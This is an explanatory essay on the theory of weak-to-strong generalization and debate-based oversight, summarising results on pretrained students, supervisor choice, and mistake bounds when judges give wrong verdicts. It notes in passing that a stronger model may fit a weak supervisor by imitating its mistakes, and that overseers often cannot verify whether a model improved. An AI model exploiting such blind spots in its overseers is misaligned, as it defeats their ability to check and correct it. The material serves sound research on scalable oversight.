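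Pretraining can reduce a hard learning problem to choosing among rules the student already knows. Suppose a student has already learned 1,000 different parities on 1,000-bit strings, and one of them is the rule the overseer wants. The supervisor's labels match that parity 60 per cent of the time, with random mistakes, and match each of the others half the time. About 2,300 labels are enough to identify the right parity with 99 per cent confidence, because choosing one of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information. Without that pretraining, the student would have to learn a 1,000-bit parity from noisy labels, which no known method can do in a practical amount of time.

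*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) models fine-tuning in much the same way. Pretraining gives the student a separate set of features for each kind of task, and the inputs for a given task fall almost entirely within one set. Training on a weak reward model's scores then has to search only a small part of the input space. The algorithm also applies a nonlinear function to each score, which can expose correlations that don't appear in the raw score, as cubing the label does for z³ − 3z.

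The 2023 experiments give some direct evidence that the students already knew much of what they seemed to learn. On many of seven language tasks, giving the largest models five correct examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them. Five examples can show a model which skill to use but are far too few to teach it a new one.

### Learning from the inputs, and training too long

A student can also learn from signals in the inputs that its supervisor can't use. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, study images made of patches, in which some patches indicate the label and another is noise. In a picture of a dog, the face might be an easy signal and the tail a hard one. The supervisor is a linear network, and its responses to the hard signal cancel out because that signal can appear with a positive or a negative sign. On images with only hard signals, the supervisor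 is right half the time. The student's ReLU units can respond to both signs.

Suppose 50 per cent of images contain only easy signals, 40 per cent contain both easy and hard signals, and 10 per cent contain only hard ones. A supervisor that has learned only the easy signals mislabels 5 per cent of all images. It correctly labels 90 per cent of the images that contain a hard signal, because most of them also contain an easy one. The student can learn the hard signals from these correctly labelled images, then use them to classify the images that the supervisor mislabels.

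Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the student reaches nearly zero error on new images while still disagreeing with the training labels the supervisor got wrong. In their experiments, training the student until it also fitted these labels raised its error back to nearly the supervisor's level. To fit a wrong label, the student has to memorise the noise in that image.

When data are scarce, the student memorises noise from the start. It can still do well on new images if it has enough examples for the signals to outweigh the noise. With fewer examples, the memorised noise ruins its answers. The proof assumes that images with both kinds of signal greatly outnumber images with only hard signals. If hard signals mostly appeared alone, the supervisor's labels would contain very little information about them.

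### Choosing a supervisor

The most accurate supervisor may not produce the best student. Suppose a student can represent the whole target but only some of the supervisor's mistakes, and it fits the supervisor's labels as closely as it can. The supervisor's squared error then splits into a part the student copies and a perpendicular part it can't represent. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the student copies 0.18, the student's error is 0.18, and the other 0.12 is both its improvement over the supervisor and its remaining disagreement with the labels. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, trace this identity to Charikar and others in 2024.

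Training a student model on a weaker supervisor's labels pushes it to agree with the supervisor, which works against any improvement over the supervisor. For classifiers, Yao and colleagues prove that the student's error can be lower than the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement, so a student that agrees with its supervisor everywhere is no more accurate.

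Li and Cai ask which of several supervisors a given student should learn from. They construct two cases in which the supervisors each have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 in the first case and 6 in the second, because in the first the student cannot represent the supervisor's largest mistakes. They also cite experiments by Goel and others in which the gain depended on both the supervisor's accuracy and how well supervisor and student complemented each other.

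Comparing supervisors with each other, even on unlimited unlabelled data, can't determine which one to choose. In one of Li and Cai's examples, each input consists of three random signs u, z and v, and the student can use only u and z. One supervisor answers 2u + z + v and the other answers −2u + z − v. The correct answer is either u/2 + v or its negative, −u/2 − v.

An overseer without correct labels sees the same inputs and answers in both cases. In the first case, a student that learns from the first supervisor has an error of 4.25, which is worse than the supervisor's 3.25. In the second case, the student has an error of 8.25, which is better than the supervisor's 11.25. The best mixture of the two supervisors gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 in one case and 3/8 in the other.

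A few correct labels can be enough to choose among weak supervisors. With m supervisors, the choice depends on at most m − 1 unknown numbers about the target, so choosing among five requires estimating at most four. The number of correct labels needed doesn't grow with the number of features the student uses. These results assume that the student's output depends linearly on its training labels, which holds when only the output weights are trained but not when fine-tuning changes the whole network.

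### Why the overseer learns nothing

In each of these cases, the student improves by using better features, a suitable penalty, early stopping or knowledge from pretraining, all of which it already has or can get from the inputs. The overseer does not learn the function in the process. After training, it has the same rule as before and a stronger model whose answers sometimes differ from that rule's. The hardness theorems still apply if the overseer tries to learn the function from those answers.

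The overseer can't tell from the disagreements whether the student has improved. Suppose the supervisor is right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions and the student disagrees with it on 20 per cent. The student is 90 per cent accurate if it is right on three quarters of the disputed questions, but 70 per cent accurate if it is right on only a quarter of them.

An overseer could distinguish these two cases with over 99 per cent confidence if it knew the correct answers to 21 randomly chosen disputed questions. But if the supervisor's answers are the best the overseer can produce, it may have no way to get even 21 correct answers. The researchers who measured the recovered gap in 2023 had correct labels for every task.

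Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their setup may be easier than supervising superhuman models. First, the pretraining data contained much human work on the same kinds of task, so the students had already seen human-level answers. Superhuman knowledge might be harder to bring out because no such examples exist. Second, future models will have learned a lot about how people think, which could make human mistakes easier to imitate than a small model's mistakes were. A student that imitates its supervisor's mistakes fits the labels better than one that gives the right answer.

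### Learning from a judge's verdicts

An overseer can train models on its verdicts in debates instead of labelling examples. The theorems about debate apply when both debaters already know how the judge decides. Lechner and colleagues study models that still have to learn this.

In each round, the environment supplies a question with two possible answers. One debater, the Proposer, picks an answer and argues for it, and the other, the Responder, argues against it. A verifier, which represents the human judge, then announces which answer the debate supports. The debaters know only that the verifier belongs to some class V. For each verifier in V, the correct answer to a question is the one that a Proposer with the right arguments can defend against any reply.

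A mistake is a round in which the Proposer picks the wrong answer. The debaters see only the verdict, not whether the Proposer made a mistake, and a wrong answer can win if the Responder argues badly. In ordinary learning from labels, by contrast, the learner finds out the right answer after each prediction.

### The debate learning dimension

Lechner and colleagues first let the two debaters cooperate as a single learner that tries to make as few mistakes as possible. An opponent chooses every question and every verdict, as long as at least one verifier in V fits all the verdicts so far. At the end, the opponent picks whichever remaining verifier makes the most of the learner's answers wrong. Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension as the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force. It plays a role similar to that of the VC dimension, and they prove that it equals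 the best mistake bound for any learner that doesn't use random choices.

For example, suppose the same question comes up in every round and there are 40 possible arguments. The correct answer is "yes" if one of them convinces the judge to say "yes", and "no" if none does. The learner can test two arguments per round, one in each debater's turn, so it may need 20 rounds to test them all. If it alternates between answering "yes" and "no" during those rounds, it makes 10 mistakes whichever answer is correct. The debate learning dimension of this class is 10, so no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes.

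The dimension measures mistakes but not computing time. The learner that achieves the bound has to consider every verifier that fits the past verdicts and every way the debates could continue, which is infeasible when the class of verifiers is large.

### Debaters with opposite goals

Lechner and colleagues show with a small example that letting each debater try to win can go wrong. The example has one question, two answers and two arguments, one of which is decisive. If the Proposer uses the decisive argument, the verifier announces the correct answer whatever the Responder says. If the Proposer uses the other argument, the verifier announces whichever answer the Responder names. The debaters don't know which answer is correct or which argument is decisive.

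The Proposer starts with a random combination of answer and argument and changes it only after losing. This limits its expected number of losses to at most 1.5, which is the best it can do against the worst possible Responder. The Responder loses every round against a Proposer that always uses the decisive argument, whatever strategy it follows. Judged by worst-case losses, all the Responder's strategies are therefore equally good, including agreeing with the Proposer every time.

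With probability 1/4, the Proposer begins with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument. If the Responder agrees, the verifier confirms the wrong answer, and nothing prompts the Proposer to change. The expected number of mistakes over T rounds is therefore at least T/4, or 250 in 1,000 rounds.

Lechner and colleagues propose judging the Responder by its regret, which counts only the losses it could have avoided. A Responder that minimises regret always names the opposite answer. The Proposer then loses with every combination except the right one, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however many rounds there are. More generally, the number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

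This example is less troubling for practical training than one might conclude from T/4, because the failure comes from judging strategies only by their worst case. Developers usually reward a debater for each round it wins, and a Responder trained that way would soon learn that disagreeing wins more often than agreeing.

The comparison between opposed and cooperating debaters has a similar weakness. In that example, the verdict on one special question is always correct, whatever the debaters argue. The answer to every other question is 0, but the Proposer has to guess which argument will hold up. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake in total, because they learn the answer to the special question from the first verdict on it.

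Opposed debaters that minimise their worst-case regret can get the special question wrong half the time, making T/2 mistakes if it comes up in all T rounds. Since the Proposer can't avoid losing half the rounds on a series of new ordinary questions, guessing at random on the special one doesn't make its worst case worse. But remembering the earlier verdict would also meet this standard and would avoid nearly all the mistakes. The example therefore shows that the standard is too weak to rule out a foolish strategy, but not that opposition itself prevents learning.

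### When some verdicts are wrong

Lechner and colleagues also consider what happens when up to k verdicts are wrong. In the example with 40 arguments, the judge might reject the convincing argument the first k times it comes up, so the learner can't rule out an argument until it has tried it more than k times. With k = 5, trying all 40 arguments six times each, two per round, takes 120 rounds, and the learner doesn't know the answer during most of them.

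For any debate learning dimension d, there is a class of verifiers for which k wrong verdicts cause about kd mistakes, or 50 in this example. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomized strategy for cooperating debaters that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average, so no class is worse than this by more than a constant factor. By contrast, a learner that sees labels makes only about k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly than k, when k labels are wrong.

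Wrong verdicts can also hide the answer completely. Lechner and colleagues describe a class in which the same answer is correct for every question, and for each question three of the four possible debates lead to the correct verdict. Debaters who argue at random and go with the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. But if the judge gives the wrong verdict in a random third of the rounds, whatever the debaters say, the share of correct verdicts drops to 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, and the verdicts carry no information. In 300 rounds, about 100 such verdicts lead to about 150 mistakes.

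The k·d bound depends on an adversary that chooses which verdicts to corrupt. If the judge in the 40-argument example rejected the convincing argument at random 10 per cent of the time, trying every argument three times would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing it. That takes 60 rounds, no matter how many wrong verdicts the judge gives later. Repetition doesn't help against a judge with a consistent bias, such as the preference for long answers that Kenton and colleagues found in their debate experiments.
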